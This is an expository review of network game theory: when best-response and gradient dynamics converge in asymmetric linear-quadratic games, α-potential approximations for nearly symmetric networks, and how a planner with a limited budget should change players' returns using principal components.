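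Without symmetry, strict monotonicity does not guarantee that full best responses converge, even if players move one at a time. Parise and Ozdaglar change one player in their four-player example. Player 1 now treats the others as complements with strength 1.5, while the other three still treat everyone as substitutes with strength 0.5. The game is still strictly monotone. From (1, 0, 0, 0), players 2, 3 and 4 move in turn to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Player 1 then moves to 1 + 1.5 × 0.875, or about 2.31. The others then drop to zero, player 1 returns to 1, and the cycle repeats.

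The table shows whether each process is certain to reach the equilibrium under three conditions, each of which guarantees that there is only one:

| Process | Symmetric network, φ strictly concave | Strictly monotone, without symmetry | Spectral radius of absolute weights in βG below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player at a time | Reaches it | Can cycle | Reaches it |
| All at once | Can cycle | Can cycle | Reaches it |
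| Very small steps | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |

The failures in the middle column weaken the case for the equilibrium only if players jump straight to their best responses. That may be true of a firm that sets its output once a year but not of one that changes it by a few units each week.

In some asymmetric networks, however, play usually does not converge to the equilibrium even when players adjust in small steps. When the one-way ring has strength 3, its unique equilibrium is ¼ for each player. If player 1 exceeds ¼ by a small amount, player 2 wants to fall below ¼ by three times that amount, and player 3 then wants to exceed ¼ by nine times that amount. Even under continuous adjustment, such disturbances grow as they travel round the ring. Play approaches the equilibrium only from exceptional starting points, such as those where all three players act alike. The equilibrium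 loses stability at strength 2, where strict monotonicity also fails. Bramoullé and colleagues show that in a symmetric network a unique equilibrium is always stable.

### Networks that become symmetric in other units

Bayer and colleagues identify two classes of asymmetric network in which best-response dynamics converge. The first builds on a suggestion by Bramoullé and colleagues that changing the units in which players measure their actions can remove some asymmetries.

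Let y_i = c_i a_i, where c_i is a positive number. If c_i is 60, for example, player i's action goes from hours to minutes. Multiplying player i's best response by c_i gives

y_i = c_i b_i + β Σ_j g_ij (c_i/c_j) y_j

The weight of j's action on i is now g_ij c_i/c_j. The players still make the same choices, so the equilibria and every adjustment process stay the same, apart from the units. The network is rescalable if some choice of the numbers c_i makes the new weights symmetric.

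For a single link with weights of 4 and 1, we need 4c_1/c_2 = c_2/c_1, which gives c_2 = 2c_1. Both weights then equal 2. In general the new weight has size √(g_ij g_ji), the geometric mean of the original weights' sizes.

The theorem of Bayer and colleagues says that a network is rescalable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Matching signs.** For every pair, g_ij and g_ji are both positive, both negative or both zero. This excludes one-way links and parasites, because multiplying by positive numbers cannot change a sign or turn zero into anything else.
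- **Equal products around loops.** For every loop of three or more players, multiplying the weights around the loop in one direction gives the same result as in the other. For three players, g_12 g_23 g_31 = g_13 g_32 g_21.

When all the weights are positive, the second condition concerns how much each link matters to one of its players relative to the other. Suppose that the link between players 1 and 2 matters twice as much to player 1 as to player 2, and that the link between players 2 and 3 matters three times as much to player 2 as to player 3. Then the link between players 1 and 3 must matter six times as much to player 1 as to player 3. Bayer and colleagues call this transitive relative importance. Andrey Kolmogorov found the same condition for a random process to look the same when run backwards.

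The conditions are enough to give every player a consistent unit. We can fix player 1's unit and work outwards, using each link to set the unit of the player at its other end. Two routes to the same player together form a loop, so the loop condition ensures that they give that player the same unit. A network with no such loops, like a line or a star, therefore needs only matching signs.

In a rescalable network c_i² g_ij = c_j² g_ji, which gives a potential in the original units:

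Σ_i c_i² (b_i a_i − a_i²/2) + (β/2) Σ_i Σ_j c_i² g_ij a_i a_j

When player i moves alone, this function changes by c_i² times the change in player i's payoff. It rises whenever a player moves to a better action, so the argument for symmetric networks applies here too. Best-response dynamics converge if every player moves regularly and the number of equilibria is finite. The lowest-eigenvalue test for a unique equilibrium also applies, because changing units does not change the eigenvalues of G.

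The theorem also includes the converse, that a quadratic function can represent all the players' best responses only in these networks. A quadratic function has a single coefficient on a_i a_j, which enters the best responses of both players. Each player's influence weights must therefore equal these shared coefficients times a positive constant specific to that player. The product of the weights around a loop is then the same in both directions, because both products contain the same coefficients and the same constants.

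Players can cycle even when all links are mutual and have the same sign. Suppose three players in a triangle of substitutes, with β = −1 and standalone returns of 1, each put a weight of 0.25 on one neighbour and 1.25 on the other, with the larger weights all running the same way round. The product of the weights around the triangle is about 1.95 in one direction and 0.016 in the other. The only equilibrium is 0.4 for each player, but from (0.8, 0, 0) activity passes around the triangle as it does in the one-way ring, with 0.8 in place of 1. Bayer and colleagues call this a "net" cycle, because subtracting the smaller weight from the larger on each link leaves a one-way ring with weights of 1.

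### Averaging over friends

The first class includes the peer-effects models in which pupils respond to their friends' average effort. If friendship is mutual and pupil i has k_i friends, then g_ij = 1/k_i for each friend j, so two friends give each other different weights if one has more friends than the other.

The influences between two friends are both positive. Around any loop of friends, each pupil contributes one factor of 1/k_i in either direction, so the products of the weights in the two directions are equal. The network is therefore rescalable, with units c_i = √k_i, and the rescaled weight between friends i and j is 1/√(k_i k_j).

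In the three-player line, for example, the middle pupil has two friends and the others have one each:

| Pupil | Friends | Row of G when averaging | Row multiplied by number of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | ½, 0, ½ | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The last column is the ordinary mutual line. Bramoullé and colleagues use the same multiplication on the payoffs. If we count each pupil's payoff k_i times, the weighted game has the potential

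Σ_i k_i (b_i a_i − a_i²/2) + β Σ a_i a_j, with the last sum over pairs of friends

Averaging makes G asymmetric without creating cycles in best-response dynamics. The same is true when pupils differ in how strongly they respond to their friends, as long as they all respond in the same direction. A pupil who does the opposite of what friends do breaks the sign condition, and so does a friendship that only one of the two pupils acts on. If Ana copies Ben and Ben ignores Ana, no choice of units makes their link symmetric.

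### Networks with weak influence

The second class allows one-way links and opposite signs but limits the size of influence. A network has weak influences if, for every player, the absolute values of the influences on that player add up to less than 1. It has weak externalities if the same is true of every player's influences on others. A change of units can give a network either property if and only if the spectral radius of |βG| is below 1, which also guarantees a unique equilibrium.

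Bayer and colleagues prove that, under this condition, best-response dynamics converge to the unique equilibrium from any starting point and in any order of moves, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. We can choose units in which the influences on each player add up to at most some γ < 1. If D is the largest distance between any player's action and their equilibrium action, a player who moves to their best response ends up at most γD from their equilibrium action, and nobody else's distance changes. Once everyone has moved, all distances are at most γD. After everyone has moved again, they are at most γ²D, and so on.

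Play also converges to the equilibrium if each mover goes only part of the way to the best response, as long as the move covers at least half of the distance and doesn't overshoot. In that case (1 + γ)/2 replaces γ, and it is still below 1.

In the one-way ring with strength 0.9, players who start from (1, 0, 0) and move in the order 3, 1, 2 choose 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18, 0.84 and so on. These choices alternate above and below the equilibrium action, 0.526, and each is 10% closer to it than the last. Unlike in a symmetric network, overshooting can keep the players from reaching the equilibrium. A player at 1 whose best response is 0.1 gets closer to it by moving to 0, and if everyone overshoots like this, the players repeat the cycle of zeros and ones.

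The bound cannot be raised above 1 in general. The ring of strength 1 has a spectral radius of 1, and so does the host-parasite pair, since √(2 × 0.5) = 1.

These networks have a different kind of potential, which is minus the sum of the players' distances from their best responses, measured in units that give the network weak externalities. When a player moves a distance x to their best response, their own term increases by x. The move also shifts the other players' best responses, but by less than x in total, because the player's influences on others add up to less than 1. The potential therefore increases.

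Every network in which no path of influence leads back to its starting point belongs to this class, however strong its links. Suppose three cities lie along a river, and each influences the next with strength 5. If we choose the units c_1 = 31, c_2 = 6 and c_3 = 1, the influence of city 1 on city 2 becomes 5 × 6/31, or about 0.97, and that of city 2 on city 3 becomes 5 × 1/6, or about 0.83, so both are below 1. The same method works for any hierarchy if we start at the bottom and choose a large enough unit for each player.

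Players can settle even in a network outside both classes. Suppose the actions of players 1 and 2 are mutual substitutes of strength 1.5, and player 3 responds to player 2 but affects nobody. The one-way link rules out the first class, and the strong substitution rules out the second. But players 1 and 2 settle because they form a symmetric pair, and player 3 then settles too. Bayer and colleagues leave open exactly in which networks best-response dynamics always converge. Answering this would require a necessary and sufficient condition for some function, of any shape, to represent all the players' best responses.

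## What if the network is nearly symmetric?

Nearly symmetric networks often fall outside the classes in which best-response dynamics are known to converge. In an example from Rokade and colleagues, four friends place nearly equal weights on one another. No change of units makes their network symmetric, because the weights around the loop of the first three friends multiply to 0.83 in one direction and 0.79 in the other. With β = 1, the feedback among the friends is also far too strong to meet the weak-influence condition. Yet their payoffs are so close to those of a symmetric network that the symmetric theory should still be roughly right.

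### A potential function with an error

Rokade and colleagues make this precise with an α-potential function. When one player moves alone, such a function φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff, give or take at most α:

|[u_i(a′) − u_i(a)] − [φ(a′) − φ(a)]| ≤ α

Here a and a′ differ only in player i's action. With α = 0, φ is an ordinary potential function.

The guarantees are about approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own action. The highest point of φ is an α-equilibrium, because any move that gained a player more than α would also raise φ.

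In the linear-quadratic game, the potential of the symmetric case still works as φ when we write it with the actual weights. Suppose player i moves from a_i to a_i′. The terms in b_i and a_i² change equally in φ and in the payoff. The interaction term in the payoff changes by β(a_i′ − a_i) Σ_j g_ij a_j, and the one in φ changes by the same expression with the average of g_ij and g_ji in place of g_ij. The gap between the two changes is

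(β/2)(a_i′ − a_i) Σ_j (g_ij − g_ji) a_j

Let ā be the largest absolute value any action can take and w the farthest any player can move. For each player, add up the mismatches |g_ij − g_ji| over everyone else, and let R be the largest of these totals. This is the largest row sum of |G − Gᵀ|, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. The gap is then at most

α = ½ |β| ā w R

If actions lie between −1 and 1, this is |β|R. It depends only on the mismatches, so mutual influence can be arbitrarily strong.

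For two players with actions between −1 and 1, no other function has a smaller error. Suppose both players start at −1. Player 1 moves to 1, then player 2 does, then player 1 returns to −1, and then player 2 does. The moving player's payoff changes sum to 4β(g_21 − g_12) over the four moves, while the changes in any function of the actions sum to zero. The error on each move is at most α, so α is at least |β||g_12 − g_21|, which is the value the formula gives.

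The size of α means little until we compare it with the payoffs. Guo, Li and Zhang (2024), in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, point out that every game with bounded payoffs has an α-potential function for a large enough α, because even the zero function works. In the one-way chain with β = 0.5, standalone returns of 1 and actions between 0 and 2, the mismatches total 1, 2 and 1, so R = 2 and α = 2. No player in this game can gain more than 2 by changing their action, so every list of actions is a 2-equilibrium and the guarantee rules nothing out.

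### The loss at the peak

The error α covers the worst move from the worst starting point. At the peak of φ the loss is much smaller. If no limit binds there, the slope of φ is zero, so player i's marginal payoff is

d_i = (β/2) Σ_j (g_ij − g_ji) a_j

A player who moves to their best response then gains d_i²/2. Since |d_i| is at most α/w, no player can gain more than α²/(2w²). Limits on actions can only reduce the gain. Halving every mismatch cuts this bound to a quarter of its value.

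Suppose Ana's weight on Ben is 1.05 and his weight on her is 0.95, with β = 0.5, standalone returns of 1 and actions between 0 and 3. φ is the potential of a symmetric pair with weights of 1, and it peaks at (2, 2). The best responses to that profile are 2.05 and 1.95, so each player could gain 0.00125 by switching, on a payoff of about 2. The formula for α gives 0.225, which is much larger than this gain. The exact equilibrium is (2.03, 1.97).

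The peak of φ can have the wrong pattern of activity even when each player's loss there is small. At the peak for the one-way chain, players 1 and 3 could each gain only 0.09 by changing their own action. But they choose the same action there, while in the exact equilibrium player 3 does far more than player 1.

In general, the exact equilibrium differs from the peak by M⁻¹d, where d is the vector of the d_i, so strong feedback can make this difference large even when the d_i are small.

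### Near-potential games

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) had already analysed games through nearby potential games in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, which studies finite games, where each player has finitely many actions. They measure the distance between two games by the maximum pairwise difference, which is the largest amount by which a player's gain from changing only their own action differs between the games. A game has an α-potential function exactly when some potential game lies within α of it on this measure. For finite games, solving a convex optimization problem gives the closest potential game. The formula of Rokade and colleagues gives a nearby one directly, though not necessarily the closest.

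Candogan and colleagues show that if a finite game is within δ of a potential game and has h possible lists of actions, best-response dynamics end up among the δh-equilibria. This is easiest to see when play cycles. Each mover's gain exceeds the rise in the potential φ by at most δ, and φ ends where it began, so the gains around the cycle add up to at most δ times the number of moves. No single gain can exceed that total. The bound is weak when there are many lists of actions. For example, ten players with two actions each have 1,024 lists, which gives a bound of 1,024δ. The game may also have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

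Closeness to a potential game is what matters. Candogan and colleagues describe a two-player game in which play settles, but lowering one payoff from just above zero to just below it makes play cycle forever, with some moves gaining the mover 2. The original game was far from any potential game, since the gains to the player who moves at each step around its four outcomes add up to almost 4.

### Two rules for stopping

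When actions are continuous, h is infinite, so the bound is useless. Rokade and colleagues instead have players ignore small gains.

Under their best-response rule, players move one at a time, and a player switches to the best response only if the gain is more than α + ε, for a chosen ε > 0. Each move raises φ by more than ε. If φ always lies between −Φ and Φ, play stops at an (α + ε)-equilibrium after at most about 2Φ/ε moves. The proof works for any smooth payoffs and any strength of feedback.

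Under their gradient rule, all players take small gradient steps at once, but a player moves only if their marginal payoff exceeds 2α/w in absolute value. The slope of φ is always within α/w of the player's marginal payoff, so the two have the same sign whenever a player moves, and small enough steps raise φ. When nobody moves and payoffs are concave in a player's own action, no player can gain more than the marginal payoff times the distance available, which is at most (2α/w) × w = 2α. Play therefore stays among the 2α-equilibria after finitely many steps. In the linear-quadratic game, the guarantee is stronger once everyone has stopped, because a player whose marginal payoff is at most 2α/w in absolute value can gain at most 2α²/w².

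Both rules require players to know α, which depends on the largest mismatch anywhere in the network. This is awkward for a theory of how players settle on actions without knowing the network. If players overestimate α, play still converges, but it may stop almost anywhere. For the host and parasite, with actions between 0 and 2, α is 5, while the moves in their cycle gain at most 0.5, so under the best-response rule neither would ever leave the starting point.

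### Four friends and a hundred players

For the four friends, with β = 1 and actions between −1 and 1, Rokade and colleagues report an error of α = 0.33, about a tenth of the largest payoff, 3.30 in absolute value. The weights they print imply an error of only 0.16, the total mismatch for the fourth friend (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.03), which is the largest of the four. Their formula for general payoffs gives twice that for these actions, which is close to the reported figure. If a fifth, more influential friend joins, with weights of about 3, the largest payoff rises to 12.48 but α rises only to 0.35.

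Even so, with an error of 0.16, players' actions can be far from their best responses. A player who could gain ε by switching to the best response may be as far as √(2ε) from it. For ε = 0.16 that distance is about 0.57, and actions span a range of length 2.

They also simulate 100 networks of 100 players, with β = 1, standalone returns of zero and actions between −1 and 1. Each pair of players has a link with weights close to 1 or close to −1, with equal probability, so the game mixes complements and substitutes. Players start from random actions. The simulations compare the two rules with their exact versions, in which players act on any gain, however small:

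| Process | Runs that converged within 10,000 iterations | Average iterations | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses, ignoring small gains | 100% | 851 | 1,325 |
| Exact best responses | 89% | 1,828 | 1,274 |
| Gradient steps, ignoring small gains | 100% | 100 | 1,269 |
| Exact gradient steps | 95% | 110 | 1,270 |

Only one player moves per iteration in the best-response processes, while every player can move in the gradient processes, so 851 best responses amount to fewer than nine turns per player. The welfare figures differ by less than 5% and cover only the networks on which all four processes converged.

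We can learn little about asymmetry from the simulations because their networks were almost symmetric. The two weights on a link differed by at most 0.000002 unless they had opposite signs, which had a probability of one in a million for each pair. The average α was 0.000078, and a single pair with opposite signs in any of the 100 networks would have raised it to about 0.02, so there were none.

By the argument about cycles, the moves in any cycle of exact best responses in these networks would gain at most 0.000078 on average, while average payoffs were about 13. Ignoring small gains mainly spares players a long series of adjustments that barely raise their payoffs.

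The gradient simulations also go beyond what the theorem covers. The theorem's limit on the step size shrinks with α² and is about 10⁻¹⁴ with these numbers. Actions would hardly move in 100 iterations with steps that small, so the simulated steps must have been much larger.

Rokade and colleagues also measure, for each network, the largest gain still available to any player as a fraction of that player's payoff. This fraction averages 0.01 after the best-response rule and 0.35 after the gradient rule. If the 2α guarantee held in these runs, only players with payoffs close to zero could have relative gains this large.

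### Which networks have a small error?

The bound adds up the sizes of the mismatches over all of a player's neighbours, so they cannot cancel. If the two weights on every link differ by 0.02, R is 0.06 with four players and about 20 with 1,000. This growth may not matter in a large group of friends, because the largest payoffs grow at the same rate and the error stays at about 2% of them. It matters more when links have mixed signs, because the neighbours' influences partly cancel in the payoffs while their mismatches still add up in the bound. In the simulated networks, the absolute weights on each player add up to about 99, but the average payoff is 13.

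The most useful result for large networks covers groups in which every player affects every other player with a weight within 1/N^r of 1, where N is the number of players and r > 1. In such a group, α is at most 2/N^(r−1), which shrinks to zero as N grows. The norms of βG keep growing, so the conditions that limit them fail by an ever wider margin.

The results for random networks are much weaker than they look. When these networks are large, α is small because they are almost certainly symmetric. In one family, each possible one-way link exists independently with probability p, and the theorem requires p to be at most 1/N^r or at least 1 − 1/N^r, with r above 2. With 100 players and r = 2.5, the first condition limits p to at most 0.00001. The expected number of links, out of 9,900 possible, is then about 0.1, so the network is probably empty. Under the second condition, it is probably complete.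 In two other families, each link of a ring is redirected, or each link of a star is deleted, with probability 1/N^r. A large network in either family almost certainly has no redirected or deleted links.

The error is large at ordinary densities. With 100 players and p = 0.5, the two weights between any pair of players differ with probability 0.5, so a typical player has a total mismatch of about 50. That player also has about 50 neighbours, so α is about as large as the payoffs.

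*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) finds something similar in finite games with random payoffs. It uses a decomposition from *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), which separates the part of a game that has a potential from a harmonic part, in which some standard learning processes cycle without converging. Its score for closeness to a potential game falls on average as players or actions are added. Learning rarely converges when the score is below 0.4 and mostly does when it is above 0.6, so learning can converge even in a game that is some way from a potential game. The linear-quadratic game splits in a similar way, since each weight g_ij is the sum of the average (g_ij + g_ji)/2, which φ uses, and the half-difference (g_ij − g_ji)/2, which α measures.

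### Welfare at the peak

Rokade and colleagues also bound how much welfare is lost if everyone plays the peak of φ instead of the actions that maximize total payoff. They assume that |β| is below ½, that no weight is larger than 1/N in absolute value, and that the limits on actions are wide enough not to bind. The best possible welfare is then at most

(1 + 2|β|)³ / (1 − 2|β|)²

times the welfare at the peak. This is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 13.5 at β = 0.25, which is too large to be reassuring.

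The bound is loose because the proof bounds the two welfare levels separately. We can compare them directly using the symmetric matrix P = β(G + Gᵀ). Along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, let b̂ be the part of the standalone returns in that direction. The best welfare is b̂²/(2(1 − λ)), and welfare at the peak is b̂²/(2(1 − λ/2)²), so their ratio is

(1 − λ/2)² / (1 − λ) = 1 + λ²/(4(1 − λ))

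Under the same assumptions, every λ is below 2|β| in absolute value. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + β²/(1 − 2|β|), which is about 1.01 at β = 0.1 and 1.13 at β = 0.25.

These assumptions also guarantee that the game has a unique equilibrium and that small gradient steps reach it, so players do not need φ to find a stable outcome. A planner might still prefer the peak of φ, and Rokade and colleagues suggest paying each player the difference between φ and their own payoff. A smaller payment has the same effect. If player i receives (β/2) a_i Σ_j (g_ji − g_ij) a_j, each weight g_ij in the payoffs becomes the average of g_ij and g_ji, and φ becomes an exact potential. These payments sum to zero across players because, on each link, one player pays what the other receives.

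### Games that unfold over time

Guo and colleagues developed their version of the theory for games in which players act continuously and chance affects the outcome. Their linear-quadratic example is a moving crowd in which each person chooses how fast to move. A person's cost increases with effort, with distance from a destination at the end and with distance from others along the way. Person j's position has weight q_ij/N in person i's cost. The error is at most a constant times R/N, where R is now the largest total mismatch of the weights q_ij. The error is zero when the weights are mutual, even if people differ in their destinations and in how chance affects them.

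They also give cases with unequal weights in which the error vanishes as the number of people, N, grows. If people stand in a line and their weights on others fall exponentially with distance, the error falls like 1/N. If the weights fall like distance to the power −κ, with κ between 0 and 1, it falls like 1/N^κ. But in both cases each person's total weight on everyone else, after division by N, falls at the same rate as the error, so the asymmetry becomes negligible only because total influence does.

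Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, study whether players can learn an equilibrium when each reacts only to their own position and all improve their own policies at the same time by gradient steps. If influence is symmetric, the policies converge to an equilibrium, and the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. Otherwise, a version that keeps policies within bounds converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error of order N R². Like the loss at the peak of φ, this error grows with the square of the mismatch. It vanishes in large groups only if the mismatch on each link shrinks faster than 1/N^1.5.

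Plank and Zhang simulate ten players in random one-way networks with link probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These networks are far from symmetric, so the bound guarantees little. The plain version of the algorithm, which puts no bounds on the policies, still converged to the exact equilibrium about as accurately as in symmetric networks. Plank and Zhang conclude that their bound is conservative.

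A one-shot version of their game suggests why. A player who wants to be near a destination and near some other players does best by choosing a weighted average of the destination and the others' positions. The weights on the others add up to less than one, however asymmetric the network is, so the row-sum condition guarantees convergence without a potential function.

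## How should a planner spend a budget in a symmetric network?

In the linear-quadratic game, a planner can change players' standalone returns, for example by paying for tutoring in a school or clearing more snow from some streets than others. The players then move to a new equilibrium. Galeotti and colleagues ask whose returns a planner with a limited budget should change, and by how much, when influence is symmetric.

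The planner moves first and changes each standalone return from b_i to b_i + y_i, where y_i can be negative. The players see the new returns and play the equilibrium. The planner wants the highest possible total payoff W, and the budget C limits the changes:

Σ_i y_i² ≤ C

Raising one player's return by 2 costs 4, the same as raising four players' returns by 1 each, which gives the planner a reason to spread the money. The planner knows the network, β and everyone's initial returns. Besides the usual limit on the spectral radius of βG, Galeotti and colleagues assume that no two eigenvalues of G are equal.

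### Welfare as a sum of squares

Equilibrium payoffs are a_i²/2 for pupils who study together and −a_i² for residents who clear snow, so in both cases total payoff has the form

W = w Σ_i a_i²

with w = ½ for the pupils and w = −1 for the residents. The theory's main results rely on this property.

The sum of squared actions equals the number of players times the sum of the squared average action and the variance of the actions. A planner who maximizes the pupils' total payoff therefore gains when pupils study more on average, and also when they study more unequal amounts.

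For the residents, the planner wants to minimize the sum of squares. If C is at least Σ b_i², the planner can set every standalone return to zero by raising municipal service to the ideal level on every street, and nobody then needs to shovel. The budget limits the planner only when C is less than Σ b_i².

### Principal components

The network's principal components are the orthonormal eigenvectors u^1, ..., u^n of G, ordered from the highest eigenvalue λ_1 to the lowest λ_n. The part of the standalone returns that lies along component ℓ is b̂_ℓ = Σ_i u_i^ℓ b_i, and ŷ_ℓ and â_ℓ are the corresponding parts of the intervention and the equilibrium actions.

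The equilibrium equation is a = b + y + βGa. Taking the part of each side along u^ℓ gives â_ℓ = b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ + βλ_ℓ â_ℓ, because G only multiplies that part by λ_ℓ. So

â_ℓ = (b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ) / (1 − βλ_ℓ)

An intervention along one component changes actions only along that component. Because the components are at right angles and have length 1, the sum of squares is the same whether we add over players or over components. The planner's problem is therefore to maximize

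W = w Σ_ℓ A_ℓ (b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ)², where A_ℓ = 1/(1 − βλ_ℓ)²

subject to Σ_ℓ ŷ_ℓ² ≤ C. The amplification factor A_ℓ is the amount by which one unit of budget along component ℓ raises the sum of squared actions if all standalone returns start at zero. The n components now compete for the same budget but do not otherwise interact. Without symmetry, the eigenvectors of G generally don't separate the problem in this way, and Galeotti and colleagues use a different decomposition.

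### Marginal return and marginal cost

Suppose the planner increases ŷ_ℓ slightly. Total payoff rises at the rate 2wA_ℓ(b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ), and the budget falls at the rate 2ŷ_ℓ. Let μ be the shadow price of the budget, which is the extra total payoff that one more unit of budget would bring. At the best intervention, the marginal return equals the marginal cost for every component:

wA_ℓ (b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ) = μŷ_ℓ

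Solving for ŷ_ℓ gives

ŷ_ℓ = b̂_ℓ × wA_ℓ / (μ − wA_ℓ)

The shadow price μ is greater than every wA_ℓ and is set so that these changes use up the whole budget. If μ were below some wA_ℓ, the planner would always gain by moving money into that component, because its return grows with the amount spent there.

The formula has two parts. The first is b̂_ℓ, so the planner spends more along a component that is already strong in the initial returns. The second is the proportional change wA_ℓ/(μ − wA_ℓ), which is larger in size for components with a larger amplification factor. The planner strengthens every component for the pupils, where this change is positive, and weakens every component for the residents, where it lies between −1 and 0. If all standalone returns start at zero and w is positive, the whole budget goes to the component with the largest A_ℓ.

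### Complements and substitutes

With complements, A_ℓ is largest for the highest eigenvalue. With substitutes, it is largest for the lowest. We can see the reason in a pair of players with a mutual link of weight 1. The eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the table shows how equilibrium actions change under each intervention:

| | Raise both returns by 1 | Raise one return by 1 and lower the other by 1 |
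|---|---|---|
| Complements, β = 0.5 | +2 and +2 | +0.67 and −0.67 |
| Substitutes, β = −0.5 | +0.67 and +0.67 | +2 and −2 |

When neighbours' actions are complements, increases in both reinforce each other. When they are substitutes, two increases work against each other, while an increase in one and a decrease in the other reinforce each other. In the 2019 preprint, Galeotti and colleagues describe raising both neighbours' returns under substitutes as wasteful.

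In larger networks, if the network is connected, every player has a positive entry in the top component, and players with many well-connected neighbours have larger entries, known as eigenvector centralities. The bottom component divides the players into two sides with most of the links running between them. In a ring of 14 players, the top component raises everyone equally, the second raises one half of the ring and lowers the other, and the bottom one raises every other player and lowers the rest. The top components therefore reflect the large-scale structure of the network, and the bottom ones reflect who is next to whom.

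The initial returns also matter. The two rival firms with standalone returns of 1 and β = −0.5 each produce 0.67 in equilibrium. The component (1, −1) has the larger factor, 4 against 0.44, but the firms' returns have no part along it. With a budget of up to 1/32, the planner does best by raising both returns equally. With a larger budget, the planner raises both by 1/8 and spends the rest on raising one firm's return and lowering the other's. At a budget of about 0.31, the firm whose return was lowered stops producing. Joint profit has then risen from 0.44 to 1.13, but the planner has created a monopoly, and the firms' total payoff doesn't include the effect on customers.

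The formula assumes that actions can be any real number, so it stops applying when actions cannot be negative and the intervention would push one below zero. Galeotti and colleagues note that, with this constraint, their results still hold up to some budget if everyone starts with a positive action. This limit is serious under substitutes, because a large intervention along the bottom component always pushes some players' actions towards zero.

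For residents clearing snow, the same component matters for the opposite reason. Suppose two neighbours have β = −0.4 and an ideal service level of 2, and the city provides a level of 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Their standalone returns are 1 and 0.5, but they shovel 0.95 and 0.12. Each one's effort discourages the other's, which turns a twofold difference in standalone returns into an eightfold difference in effort. With a budget of 0.2, the best policy raises service by 0.88 for the first resident and 0.14 for the second. They then shovel 0.46 and 0.24, and total payoff rises from −0.92 to −0.27.

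### Small and large budgets

When the budget is close to zero, its shadow price is very high, and ŷ_ℓ is nearly proportional to A_ℓ b̂_ℓ. Every component present in the initial returns gets some of the money. Equivalently, the planner changes players' returns nearly in proportion to M⁻¹a*, where a* is the initial equilibrium, because a small rise in a_j changes total payoff in proportion to a_j, and M⁻¹ gives the effect of each return on each action.

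If w is positive, μ falls towards the largest wA_ℓ as the budget grows. Spending along the component with the largest A_ℓ grows without limit, while spending along every other component approaches a fixed amount. The best intervention therefore approaches √C u^1 with complements and √C u^n with substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues call these interventions simple because each player's share depends only on the network, not on anyone's initial return.

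*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) extends the solution by components, including the limits for small and large budgets, to games that unfold over time and to very large symmetric networks.

### The budget on the mutual line

In the three-player mutual line, the eigenvalues √2, 0 and −√2 have the eigenvectors (0.50, 0.71, 0.50), (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.50, −0.71, 0.50). At β = 0.5 the amplification factors are 11.66, 1 and 0.34. The table shows what a budget of 1 can do if the standalone returns are all 1:

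| Use of the budget | Change in returns | New actions | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 3) | 17 |
| All on player 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (4.5, 5, 3.5) | 28.75 |
| All on player 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 6, 4) | 34 |
| Equal shares | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | (4.73, 6.31, 4.73) | 42.30 |
| Best intervention | (0.50, 0.70, 0.50) | (4.71, 6.41, 4.71) | 42.73 |

The best intervention is almost exactly the top component, but it is only 1% better than equal shares, which require no knowledge of the network. Most of the gain over the policies that favour one player comes from the quadratic cost, which lets the planner change three returns by 0.58 each with the budget that would change one by 1.

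Suppose instead that the initial returns are 2, 1 and 0. With the same budget of 1, the best change at β = 0.5 is (0.53, 0.70, 0.47), and the middle player still gets the largest increase. At β = 0.1 the factors are closer together, at 1.36, 1 and 0.77, and the best change is (0.81, 0.57, 0.14). When influence is weak, the planner mostly raises the returns that are already high.

### The gap between eigenvalues

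Galeotti and colleagues give a budget above which the simple intervention is certain to be nearly as good as the best one. Let W* be the best total payoff and W^s the total payoff from the simple intervention. With complements and positive w, W*/W^s is below 1 + ε if

C > (2 Σ b_i² / ε) × (A_2 / (A_1 − A_2))²

Above this budget, the best intervention also puts more than a share 1 − ε of its budget along the top component. With substitutes, the two lowest eigenvalues replace the two highest. The required budget is large when the two largest factors are close, because two components then give nearly the same amplification and the initial returns determine how to split the budget between them.

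On the mutual line with standalone returns of 1, the simple intervention is guaranteed to come within 10% of the best total payoff once the budget exceeds about 0.53 at β = 0.5, or about 472 at β = 0.1. The second bound is far higher than necessary because equal returns already lie close to the top component. At β = 0.1, the simple intervention is within 1% of the best for every budget. With returns of 2, 1 and 0, the bound is even higher, at 787, but the simple intervention falls short by only about 6% at budgets between 1 and 4.

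With complements, the gap between the top two eigenvalues is large in a cohesive network and small in one that divides into communities. All players have the same sign in the top component, but some must have the opposite sign in the second. If those players form a separate community, few links join players with opposite signs, so the second eigenvalue is nearly as large as the first.

For example, in the earlier network of two fully linked groups of four players joined by a single link, the two largest eigenvalues are 3.30 and 2.79. If the eight players instead sit at the corners of a cube, with three neighbours each, the two largest are 3 and 1. At β = 0.1, the bound for the two-group network is about 17 times the bound for the cube.

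With substitutes, the best intervention depends on whether there is one good way to divide the players into two sides or several. Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks. The first is bipartite and has lowest eigenvalues of −3 and −1.64. The second has −2.62 and −2.30, so a second division, orthogonal to the first, is almost as good. The best intervention in the first network is mostly along the bottom component even for fairly small budgets, while in the second the next-lowest component keeps a substantial share even when the budget is quite large. If β = −0.1 and initial returns are the same, the bound is about 23 times higher for the second network.

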